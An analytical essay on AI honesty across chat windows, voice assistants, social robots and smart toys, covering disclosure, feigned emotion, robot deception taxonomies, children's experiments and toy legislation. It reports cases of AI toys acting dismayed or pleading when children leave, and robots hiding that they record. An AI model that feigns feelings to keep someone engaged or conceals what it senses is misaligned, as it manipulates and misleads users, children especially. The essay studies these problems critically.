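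Deciding how to tell a child that the bear is an AI is harder. The notice has to suit the child's age and be easy to understand, so print on the box isn't enough. The bear could say, "I'm a computer program inside a toy, and nobody is talking through me." But a four-year-old might think that a "computer program" is a kind of bear, or part of the game. A child who understands the sentence may still think that the bear has feelings. The studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed don't show whether children under seven recognise such disclaimers.

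The duty applies to each new person, so the toy also has to tell a friend who comes to play. A bear without a camera may not detect that a different child has picked it up. The safest course is to repeat the sentence at the start of every session, but a child who hears it every day may soon treat it as a catchphrase.

So the law can require a disclosure even if no one knows which words would work. A toymaker could test the wording by playing the sentence to children and then asking them, away from the bear, who or what had been talking. A child who can repeat the sentence but thinks a tiny man lives inside the bear has not understood it.

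### Reminders during a conversation

A single notice at the start may lose its effect over months of daily conversation. WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that states including New York and California want companies to add reminders that their chatbots aren't real. The European Commission also thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary in riskier settings, such as AI companions and systems that talk to children.

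American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object to making such reminders compulsory. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is, so a reminder tells them nothing new. It may also make an isolated person more distressed by pointing out, perhaps at a bad moment, that no human is there.

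The first objection is persuasive. People often respond to a machine as though it had a mind while saying that it has none, so reminding them may change little. There is also little sign that users often forget they are talking to an AI. Of the 356 reports of uncertainty that *RealityTest* classified, only 7 concerned AI companions or therapy. That is weak evidence, though, because someone who had completely forgotten wouldn't report being unsure.

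The claim about harm is plausible but untested. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. A reminder could even have the opposite effect from the one lawmakers want. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people were less afraid to disclose things about themselves when they believed that no human was controlling the interviewer. If that also holds for companion chatbots, reminding users that they are talking to a machine could encourage them to confide more.

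A timed reminder also suits some forms better than others. A chat window can show it beside the conversation, where a user can ignore it, but a voice assistant or a robot has to interrupt itself to give one. A toy's timed reminder could break into a bedtime story, or never play if the child stops after ten minutes. Disclosing when the child asks or seems confused would fit the way children play, but the model would have to tell whether a four-year-old is confused or has only gone quiet.

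## Honesty about feelings, abilities and limits

A toy bear can truthfully tell a child that it is a computer program and still suggest, by sighing when the child puts it down, that it minds being left. A tear, a lowered gaze or a pause before an answer can also shape what people believe about an AI, and telling them that it is an AI may not change those beliefs.

The sigh raises a question of honesty about nature, which means not misleading people about what kind of thing the AI is, including whether it is human or has feelings. Honesty about limits means not misleading them about what the AI knows, perceives, remembers or can do. A toy bear with glass eyes and no camera can mislead people about its limits because the eyes suggest that it can see.

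### Danaher's three kinds of deception

The philosopher John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, defines deception by robots in a way that covers gestures and appearance as well as speech. A robot deceives someone if it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading, and if this serves some further purpose. The purpose may be the robot's own or somebody else's, such as the manufacturer's. Danaher then sorts deceptions by what they are about:

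- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot does have.

Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the outside world by the same rules as human lies. The other two kinds both fall under "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of humanlike features to mislead people about what a robot is or what it is doing. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classified its varieties and the harms they can cause. They argue that people respond automatically to humanlike features and then expect human abilities, so people don't protect themselves against a machine that can, for example, see in infrared. According to *Block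 that metaphor* (2018), an early draft of their paper also suggested that designers could build the opposite, "honest anthropomorphism", into household robots along with privacy protections.

Danaher objects to the term because it doesn't distinguish pretending to have an ability from hiding one. A product can do either without the other, and Danaher thinks hiding an ability is much worse.

### Four cases

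*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an article on the privacy harms of home robots, gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes to the wall while someone gets dressed but keeps recording with a concealed camera. This is hidden state deception, because looking away normally means that a person isn't watching. A sticker saying "AI" on the robot's chest would not change that. A toy bear with glass eyes and no camera, by contrast, appears to see when it can't. Eyes can also suggest more than sight. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people were far more likely to think a very realistic robot could act independently and feel emotion if it had eyes.

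It is less clear whether the robot deceives anyone if nobody meant it to. An engineer might have added the eye movements to make the robot seem lively and put the camera elsewhere because it fitted there. By Danaher's definition, that is deception only if it serves a further purpose. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robots, argued in 2021 that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, because the false belief is what matters. Their definition seems more useful to the person getting dressed, who has been recorded whether or not anyone planned to mislead them.

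Breathing sounds in an AI's voice suggest a body it doesn't have, but whether they mislead anyone depends on what the listener already knows. The owner of a smart speaker knows it is a machine and may hear a breath only as a sign that the voice is about to speak. On a call from an unknown number, the same breath helps conceal that the caller is a machine.

A toy that says "I'll miss you" claims a feeling and implies that something will go on inside it while the child is away. If the toy only runs when someone talks to it, that implication is false, so the sentence is misleading whether or not machines can feel. It may also serve the maker's interest in keeping the child playing. The consumer group PIRG reported in 2025 that some of the AI toys it tested acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. Because testers look for problems, this shows that toys on sale can behave this way,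 but not how often a child would encounter it.

The meaning of a chatbot's "I understand" depends on the message it answers. After "convert this recipe to grams", it means the chatbot has grasped the request, which the user can check from the result. The same reply to "my father died last week" can suggest that the chatbot knows what grief is like, which the user has no way to check. Banning the phrase would remove the harmless use along with the doubtful one. Philosophy News' *The Precautionary Approach to AI* seeks a compromise. It accepts that ChatGPT shouldn't be so robotic that it puts people off, but objects to a chatbot claiming to be anyone's friend.

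### Is it deceptive to feign a feeling?

Critics of robots that laugh, cry or express concern say that such behavior makes people think the relationship is mutual when it isn't. Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, accepts that simulated thinking might be a kind of thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling". The Sharkeys are more concerned that an illusion of feeling can lead people to trust a robot too much and to use it as company for those who are vulnerable, such as young children or people with dementia. In their view, deception by social robots, including feigned emotion, is wrong only when it harms people or society.

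Danaher replies that feigned emotion usually isn't deception. The argument rests on ethical behaviourism, Danaher's term for the view that people should decide how to treat a robot by how it behaves. People can't look inside a partner's mind to confirm that the love is real, so they go by what the partner says and does. Danaher denies that biology should override this kind of evidence. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and nobody concludes from a brain scan that their affection is fake. On this view, if a robot behaved affectionately in a full and consistent way, people would be justified in treating its affection as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

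Language models make this argument harder to accept. They learn from text in which people say they miss each other, so they would probably produce such sentences whether or not they felt anything. Behavior is good evidence of a feeling only if it would be surprising without the feeling. Danaher also requires the behavior to be complete and consistent, and a talking bear may well fail that test. If the bear says it will miss a child but shows no sign the next day of having noticed the child's absence, its behavior is evidence against what it said. The same model may also be telling another customer, under different instructions, that it has no feelings.

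Another reply to the critics is that users know what they are dealing with and play along. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares talking machines to stage magic. An audience at a magic show enjoys the illusion without believing that the assistant has been sawn in half, and nobody accuses the magician of lying. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues don't require a false belief at all, because they affect people immediately, before any theory about the robot's mind comes into play.

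The comparison with magic works best for an adult who has chosen the show and can leave. It works less well for a four-year-old, who may not know there is a trick, or for someone with dementia, who may know in the morning but not in the evening. Even an adult who is sure a toy has no feelings can feel guilty about switching it off while it pleads. Damiano and Dumouchel would say the toy hasn't deceived anyone, because no false belief is involved. Leong and Selinger worry about this kind of automatic response because companies can exploit it. They can both be right, since a cue may manipulate people without deceiving them, so a company that makes its toy plead can't defend itself just by pointing out that its customers know the toy is a machine.

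### What the public thinks

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 adults. Each person read one of three short stories, rated how much they approved of the robot's behavior (−100 to +100) and how deceptive it was (0 to 100), and said whether it was deceptive at all.

| Story | Approval | Deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
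|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | +23 | 62 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental films a guest without the guest's knowledge | −75 | 78 | 73% |
| A robot in a shop, carrying a couch with a colleague, says it will feel sore tomorrow | −39 | 60 | 55% |

People objected most to hidden filming, as Danaher would expect. They were less willing to accept that feigned states aren't deceptive. Only 22% said the complaining robot wasn't being deceptive, and another 23% were unsure. Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about this story than about the others, but that didn't happen. These answers matter to Danaher's argument because its definition of deception depends on what people expect of a signal, and many of these people apparently expected a robot that complains of soreness to be able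 to feel sore.

The study used only one story for each type of deception, and the stories differ in much more than that type. The lie about the husband spares a woman pain, whereas the feigned soreness leads a colleague to excuse the robot from work. Secretly filming a guest would be wrong even with an ordinary camera, and 111 of the 161 people who read that story said the owner or manager of the house was deceptive too. The robot in that story also does nothing to suggest that it isn't filming, so the story doesn't test the misleading gaze that worries Kaminski and colleagues.

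Danaher thinks hidden recording is worse when a companion robot does it, because it betrays a relationship. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thin" relations, such as buying something in a shop, with "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a robot that shares someone's life and shows affection can become part of a thick relation, and that it then owes its loyalty to the user rather than the manufacturer. He says critics who think all such relationships are fake can't easily explain why spying by a robot friend is especially wrong.

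They may have an easier time than Danaher suggests. Someone conned by a person pretending to be a friend suffers something worse than theft by a stranger, because the con artist invited their trust and then used it. A toymaker that encourages a child to think of a toy bear as a friend could owe the child loyalty for the same reason, even if the bear can't be a friend. Danaher also mentions a legal model for this loyalty, the duty that lawyers and trustees owe their clients, which doesn't depend on friendship. That duty currently covers only a narrow range of professional relationships.

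### Telling children what a robot lacks

If a robot's feigned feelings mislead children, an obvious remedy is to tell them that the robot has no feelings. Caroline van Straten, Jochen Peter and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested this in several experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot.

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 144 children aged 8 or 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child. An adult sitting beside them interrupted 14 times. The adult told half of the children, chosen at random, that Nao was made of plastic and wires, couldn't be happy or sad, didn't care if it lost a game and couldn't worry about what others thought of it.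 The other half heard remarks of the same length about fairy tales, soccer and other topics.

The adult also showed the children some of Nao's limits. When Nao asked a question with only two allowed answers, fries or pancakes, the adult suggested that the child answer something else, such as pizza, and pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly. Later the adult turned Nao around, and it carried on facing the wrong way. Another researcher then interviewed each child in a separate room.

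| What children rated, from 1 to 5 | Unrelated remarks | Told what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao can think, choose and have emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| I trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All of these differences except the one in closeness are statistically significant. The biggest drop, in the belief that Nao can think and have emotions, is also the hardest to interpret. The questions closely matched what the adult had just said, so a child could have answered them correctly from memory without being convinced. On a picture scale from 1 (a human) to 9 (a machine), the children who had heard 14 reminders of Nao's limits placed it at 6.0 on average, still nearer the middle than the machine end. The other children placed it at 5.0.

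Earlier studies found that children's views of a robot changed little when they were told how it worked or saw someone program it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that those explanations covered the wrong subject. Children can accept that people built a robot and still think it has feelings, so the explanation has to address feelings directly.

Children's feelings of closeness may have persisted because they can be fond of something without thinking it is alive, as they are of stuffed animals. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. The published figures are compatible with anything from a slight rise in closeness to a fall of about 0.4 points, almost as large as the fall in trust.

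In a later experiment, reported in *Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023), the robot itself gave children the information. The researchers had used an adult in 2020, partly because children would find an adult more credible and partly because a robot that explains its lack of self-awareness seems to be displaying some. In the 2023 experiment, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or didn't mention it. Children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. The analysis suggests that closeness and trust both fell because the children saw the robot as less humanlike, and that closeness also fell because they saw it as less like themselves.

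The larger sample could explain why closeness fell in 2023 and not in 2020. Children might also be hurt more when the robot says "I can't like you" than when an adult says the same about it. To test this, an experiment would need to have the robot and an adult say the same sentences to children.

Openness can change how children see a robot without changing how close they feel to it or how much they trust it. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot that a person was controlling, either openly or in secret. Children who knew about the operator thought the robot was less autonomous and less humanlike. Separately, the robot described itself to some of the children, and they saw it as less similar to them. Neither kind of openness affected closeness or trust.

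Whether a fall in trust is good depends on what the children were trusting the robot to do. One of the questions in 2020 was whether Nao could keep a secret. A child probably shouldn't trust an internet-connected toy with a secret, because a company may store the conversation. That risk doesn't depend on whether the toy has feelings, so telling children that it feels nothing might make them a little more careful without teaching them about the risk.

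Children's trust in a robot also depends on which capacities it lacks. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, described identical-looking robots to 287 children aged 6 to 9, giving each robot a different kind of mental capacity or none. On factual matters, children preferred to trust a robot that could think and perceive over one with social and emotional capacities, but they showed no such preference in a social setting. They began to judge the robots differently between ages 7 and 8, and the differences grew with age. A warning that a toy has no feelings may therefore have little effect on whether an older child believes the facts it states, and may mean even less to a five-year-old. None of van Straten and colleagues' experiments included children that young.

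The 2020 script also wouldn't work for a current toy that runs on a language model. The adult told children that they couldn't really talk to Nao because it could only say what someone had already put into its computer. That was true of Nao, but the newer toy composes new replies and would have no trouble with "pizza". A child who had just seen this would have good reason to doubt an adult who said the toy couldn't do it. Parents and toymakers would need to explain that something can answer almost anything and still not feel what it says, which is much harder to demonstrate than a robot facing the wrong way.

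### How sure the AI sounds

Honesty about limits includes how confident an AI sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer.

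The study measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets six right, but readers think each one is 85% likely to be right, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who rated all ten answers at 60% would have no calibration gap but could not tell which four were wrong.

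People overestimated how accurate the models' answers were when they read the default explanations, which left out how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, summarises the problem as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know.

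This remedy depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia and identifying drawings. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident. Asking a chatbot to predict its performance differs from measuring the probability it gives to a particular answer, so the two studies don't conflict. But an AI that says "I'm sure" because people usually talk that way may be less informative than one whose wording follows a measured probability. Both studies used models that are no longer current, and newer ones may judge their own performance better.

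Steyvers and colleagues used written answers, where only the words can express doubt. Speech can also convey doubt through hesitation and intonation, which may contradict the words. If a voice assistant says "probably" in a brisk, confident tone, the listener may remember the tone better than the word.

Adding hesitations to make a voice sound human can mislead listeners about how confident the system is. The expressive voice in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' diagnosis experiment said the German equivalent of "um", but this did not reflect lower confidence in some recommendations than in others. Listeners who take such an "um" as a sign of doubt will be misled, and those who learn to ignore it will miss the warning if a later version hesitates only when its confidence is low. A two-second silence may also sound like careful thought when the cause is a slow connection. Arora and colleagues'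 avatar looked around during such delays, which could suggest that it was considering the question.

A robot's body can mislead people about its limits in similar ways. If it nods while someone speaks, the speaker will probably assume that it has heard and understood, even if the speech recognition has failed. A toy that plays a wise storyteller, such as Curio's Grem, is less convincing in the role if it keeps saying it is unsure, so the toymaker has a reason to make it sound certain. Children have less general knowledge than adults, which makes it harder for them to notice its mistakes.

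## Whether honesty needs a different implementation in each form

A programmer who reads "I might be wrong about that" in a chat window can look the answer up. A four-year-old who hears the same words from a toy bear may not know there is anything to look up. One argument for building honesty differently into each form runs as follows:

1. Whether an AI is honest depends on the beliefs it can foreseeably cause.
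2. The same words cause different beliefs in different forms.
3. So the same behavior can be honest in one form and misleading in another.
4. So companies have to implement honesty differently in each form, even though the standard of honesty stays the same.

Implementation means whatever a company does to meet the standard, such as training the model, writing its instructions, choosing its voice or adding a light that shows when the microphone is on. The conclusion is largely right about what an AI senses, records and remembers, but the evidence for it is much weaker on feelings.

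### Judging an AI by the beliefs it causes

On a stricter view, people are dishonest only if they assert something they believe to be false. A toy's glass eyes assert nothing, so they can't be dishonest in this sense. This view is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether the model believes anything. The Sharkeys hold that deception depends on the beliefs a product causes. If honesty does too, we can judge a product's honesty without settling what the model believes or what anyone intended.

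Consumer law already works much like this. Since 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission has treated a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. When a company aims a product at children, the commission considers how children would understand the claim. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

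Some people will form false beliefs about a product whatever the company does. A few adults will think a chatbot loves them even if it denies this every day, and the company can foresee that. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of adults using a chat window think a person is typing the replies, and that 40% of four-year-olds think a person is talking through their bear. The chat company may have done all it reasonably could, but the toymaker almost certainly hasn't. A usable standard therefore has to depend on how many people a product misleads, how much the mistake could hurt them and how easily the company could have prevented it, but there is no agreed threshold.

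Judging by effects also shifts attention from the model to the product. If a toymaker adds a camera but doesn't mention it in the model's instructions, the model may tell a child "I can't see you" when it has no information showing that this is false. The product has then misled the child, even though the model hasn't lied.

### How far form changes belief

In some experiments, people formed different beliefs from the same words depending on whether they heard or read them. Schroeder and Epley's participants were more likely to think a human had created a script when they heard it than when they read it. González and colleagues found that listeners were worse than readers at judging answers when the evidence was a whole passage.

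In two other studies, both small, Kim and colleagues and Darwesh and colleagues found no clear difference in how people rated an AI when it had the body of the robot Pepper. A robot's body also didn't make the holiday assistant Otto seem more humanlike, intelligent or trustworthy. The Otto experiment was much larger, so its result is harder to dismiss, even though the robot appeared only on video.

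Given these results, a company has little reason to assume adults will think a robot has feelings just because it has a body, though the results don't rule out that form affects adults. There is almost no evidence either way for young children.

People can believe different things about two forms of an AI and be wrong about both. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's written answers. If a voice makes the answers seem slightly more accurate, the spoken version is more misleading, but the written version is misleading too. The same behavior is honest in one form and misleading in another only if people's belief is roughly accurate in the first and false in the second.

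### The same words can be true in one form and false in another

Words mislead people when the beliefs they cause in a given form don't match the facts about the product in that form. The four-step argument considers only how the beliefs change from one form to another. A better argument for the same conclusion also considers how the facts change.

A chatbot with no access to a camera can truthfully say "I can't see you", but the same sentence is false when a robot says it while filming. People understand the sentence the same way in both cases, so the difference has nothing to do with psychology. Similarly, "I'll remember that" may be true when a chatbot with a memory says it, but it is false from a toy that keeps nothing from the previous day.

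A product can also behave differently from how its maker describes it. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that one toy in PIRG's 2026 tests took photographs even with a setting on that should have prevented it. If that toy had said "I'm not taking pictures", it would have misled an adult as easily as a child.

The null results therefore don't affect what an AI should say about sensing, recording or memory, but they do matter for what it should say about feelings. Whatever is true about a model's feelings is presumably much the same in a toy bear as in a chat window, so only a difference in what people believe could justify treating the two differently.

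### Whether one implementation could serve every form

A company could avoid separate implementations by designing for the most demanding form and using that design in every form. A sentence simple enough for a four-year-old might bore a programmer, but it wouldn't mislead one. This approach could work for "I'm a computer program, and nobody is talking through me", but not for "I have no camera", which isn't true of every product, or for clickable sources, which a speaker without a screen can't show.

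Another possibility is to use the same rule and training for every device. A developer could train a model to describe only what its device can sense, store and do, using a list supplied by the device's manufacturer. Manufacturers would still have to deal with features the model doesn't control, such as a toy's eyes or a recording light.

There are four main views about where to put the effort, and they can be combined.

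### Train one behavior into every model

Gausen and colleagues take this view in proposing disclosure by design. They argue that labels are easy to add but hard to enforce, because there may be no central platform to inspect and deployments can be spread across many countries.

The toy market supports their case. PIRG reported in March 2026 that more than 20 toys ran on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with very little vetting. Google's terms forbid using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but some toys used them anyway. If developers trained their models to be truthful, that behavior would carry over even to toys the developers had never heard of.

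*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, mostly gives the model considerations to weigh instead of a rule for each situation. But it has a firm rule, quoted in Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI character. The word "sincerely" allows a denial as part of a game, but the model has to judge when a child is playing.

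The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on a general rule against lying. A developer can give the model an AI persona but can't instruct it to lie to users. A toymaker could therefore name the model Teddy, but apparently couldn't have it claim to be human.

In these versions, neither document has separate rules for robots or toys. OpenAI's has some for spoken conversation, but they cover matters such as accents and interruptions, not honesty. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (Dicki, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT*), but most children who play with talking toys are younger than that.

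A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models don't yet fully reflect it, and tests of disclosure found large differences between models from the same company.

The main weakness of this approach is that a developer can train only the model's output. Training can't remove glass eyes or turn off a camera, and the model may have no information about the device it is used in. Cutting off a careless customer doesn't always work either. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access in 2025, but the Miami Herald (2026) later found the company's bear on sale with a GPT feature.

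### Fit notices and design to each product

A manufacturer knows where the microphone is and who is likely to hold the toy, so it can do things that the developer of a general-purpose model can't do for every product. It can wire a recording light to the microphone's power supply, so that no software error can leave the light off while the microphone is on. It can also put a shutter over a camera, make a robot's gaze follow what the camera is recording, and choose words that suit a five-year-old.

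Some manufacturers have improved their products under pressure. The National (2025) reports that FoloToy changed its bear after an internal safety audit. According to Giella, PIRG found that the Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, was less likely than in earlier tests to protest when testers ended a conversation. Parents can also turn off its chatbot.

In January 2026, Curio answered criticism from Common Sense Media, which reviews children's technology, by saying that using AI for children "carries a heightened responsibility". It told Education Week that it had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). The makers of Miko 3 and another toy, Bondu, didn't respond.

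But this approach relies on every manufacturer being willing and able to do the work, and some may not be willing, since a toy that seems alive may sell better. The toy that took unexpected photographs had a privacy setting that didn't work. The National reports that Miko's disclaimers warned that the company might share some data, but a five-year-old won't read them. The manufacturer also has to check the product again whenever the model behind it changes.

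### Make machines look and sound like machines

In 2010, a group brought together by two British research councils drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers shouldn't make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. This doesn't require robots to look mechanical. In its commentary, the group accepted that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence, provided people can find out what it really is. It compared finding out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*.

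IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out levels of transparency that assessors can check, with separate scales for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the levels start with written information and go up to systems that can explain on request what they have just done. The standard doesn't prescribe an appearance, so it is closer to fitting information to each audience than to making every robot look mechanical.

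A visibly mechanical body still has an advantage over notices because it constantly reminds everyone in the room that it is a machine, including a visitor who missed the announcement and a child who can't read. The manufacturer doesn't have to rely on anyone asking.

Looking or sounding like a machine seems to have little effect on some of the beliefs that matter most. An older synthetic voice didn't make Otto seem less trustworthy, a flat voice was about as persuasive as an expressive one in the diagnosis experiment, and most of the children who met Robovie thought it had feelings. People may recognize from a mechanical appearance that they aren't looking at a human and still not be convinced that the machine feels nothing.

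A mechanical voice can also lead people to mistake a person for a machine. Someone who trusts it with a secret because "it's only a machine" may be talking to a person, as people were when they mistook IVO's human operators for an AI. Mechanical voices can also be hard to understand. A chat window has no body or voice to change, but its wording can be plainer.

### Keep some forms from some users

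California and New York have both passed temporary bans on AI toys, and Amazon has restricted which ones it sells.

| | California | New York | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | Toys with a companion chatbot, for children under 16 | Toys with an AI chatbot, for children 12 and under | AI-enabled toys |
| **Rule** | No manufacture or sale | No manufacture, distribution or sale | Brands need approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements |
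| **In force** | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Five years from 22 February 2027 | Reported on 2 December 2026, with no end date |
| **Enforcement** | Civil lawsuits | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Removal from the store |

The governor signed the Californian law, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), includes the age limit and the end date but no start date. Giella gives the start as 1 January 2027, when Californian laws passed that autumn normally take effect. An earlier draft covered toys for anyone under 18. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The details of New York's penalties are from Hughes (2026), *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*.

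California's definitions treat forms differently. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a person's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, unless it sustains a relationship or tends to provoke emotional responses. A toy has to be a physical product, so the same character in a phone app isn't covered. The app falls under existing rules, which require the company to tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI. In effect, the state doesn't accept that notice as enough for a toy.

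New York also combines two approaches, with a toy law that removes one form of AI from sale and a separate law that regulates chatbot behavior. The separate law, in force from 1 January 2027, bars companies from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The toy bill as introduced in the New York State Senate also provided for a study by several state agencies.

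Reports differ on the scope of Amazon's decision. WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) describes Amazon as removing all AI toys until companies can prove the toys are safe. Amazon's statement is narrower and mentions only advance approval and additional requirements. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the decision more narrowly, as a rule about unapproved brands.

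The advocacy group Fairplay says the products removed included toys from Miko, Curio and Alilo. It says a few AI toys were still on sale, AI companions for adults remained available, and eBay had not yet taken the same action as Amazon. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements.

Miko replied that its robot is educational, is built around safety and parental control, and beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests. It also pointed out that PIRG's 2026 report had found the robot's safeguards the most consistent. Amazon's removal of the robot suggests that the retailer isn't only taking down the toys that did worst in tests. In June 2026, before the Californian bill passed, The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* said that the trade group was working with an industry coalition on related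 proposals.

Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote California's law, calls it a pause to get the protections right. This is a good argument in the case of the youngest children. A four-year-old can't weigh the risks, and if nobody knows which words would make the child understand what is talking, a toymaker can't solve the problem by printing a better notice or training the model to answer more truthfully.

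Other arguments for the ban have less to do with toys. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, cites a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after forming an emotional relationship with a chatbot. His death is a serious reason to regulate chatbots for teenagers, but he wasn't using a toy, and the ban doesn't cover chat apps.

Opponents included the California Retailers Association, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Reason Foundation's testimony on the earlier draft, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), argued that the approach was too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. For instance, a toy that helps a shy child practise conversation falls under the same ban as one that explains how to light matches. The enacted text also has no exception for research,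 so a Californian laboratory might need legal advice before building a talking bear for an experiment.

New York's age limit fits the evidence slightly better than California's. The 15-year-olds who met Robovie were more sceptical that it had feelings than the 9- and 12-year-olds were, and a 15-year-old who can't buy a talking robot can still talk to the same model on a phone. But one experiment from 2012 is weak evidence for choosing an age, and neither state's limit is based on tests of current toys.

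### What can be shared and what has to be separate

None of the four approaches covers every duty. A developer can train the behavior in the "shared" column once for all forms, but the manufacturer has to build whatever is in the other columns for its own product. Separate work is most justified for sensing, recording and memory, where the facts differ between forms, and least justified for feelings, where the entries for robots and toys are mainly precautions.

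| Duty | Shared | Separate: text chat | Separate: voice assistant | Separate: social robot | Separate: smart toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Being an AI** | A truthful answer to anyone who sincerely asks | A label in the window | A spoken announcement | An announcement, including when a person is operating it | A spoken sentence that children have shown they understand |
| **Feelings** | No invented feelings to keep someone talking | Little or nothing | Limits on sighs and other emotional sounds | Limits on sad faces and gestures | Limits on pleading, especially at goodbyes |
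| **Sensing and recording** | Answers based on an accurate list of the device's sensors | A list of the files, images and microphones it can use | A light wired to the microphone | A gaze that matches what the camera records | A light, a camera shutter and an explanation for parents |
| **Uncertainty** | Wording that matches the model's measured confidence | Sources the user can open | A tone that fits the words, and sources sent to a phone | No nodding when speech recognition has failed | Simple words, and advice to ask an adult about anything dangerous |
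| **Memory** | Truthful answers about what the system keeps | A page where users can read and delete it | A spoken summary on request | A check on who is speaking before it recalls anything private | Controls for parents, and a way to tell the child who else can listen |

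## How to test honesty across forms

Suppose a home robot deletes its camera pictures at once but sends sound recordings to its manufacturer. Whenever anyone asks what it keeps, it replies, "I don't keep any pictures of you." A tester who asks 100 times gets 100 true answers. But when 100 owners say what they think the robot keeps, 60 of them say "nothing", because they took the remark about pictures as a general reassurance. (The numbers are invented.)

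The tester ran a system test, which compares what a product says and does with the facts about it. Asking the owners was a belief test, which compares what users think with the same facts. The robot passed the system test but failed the belief test. A chatbot that says it grew up in Leeds fails a system test but could pass a belief test if every adult who reads the sentence takes it as a joke.

Companies have a reason to prefer system tests to belief tests, since a computer can run thousands of system tests overnight. Belief tests need human participants, who have to be children when the product is a talking toy.

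### What existing tests leave out

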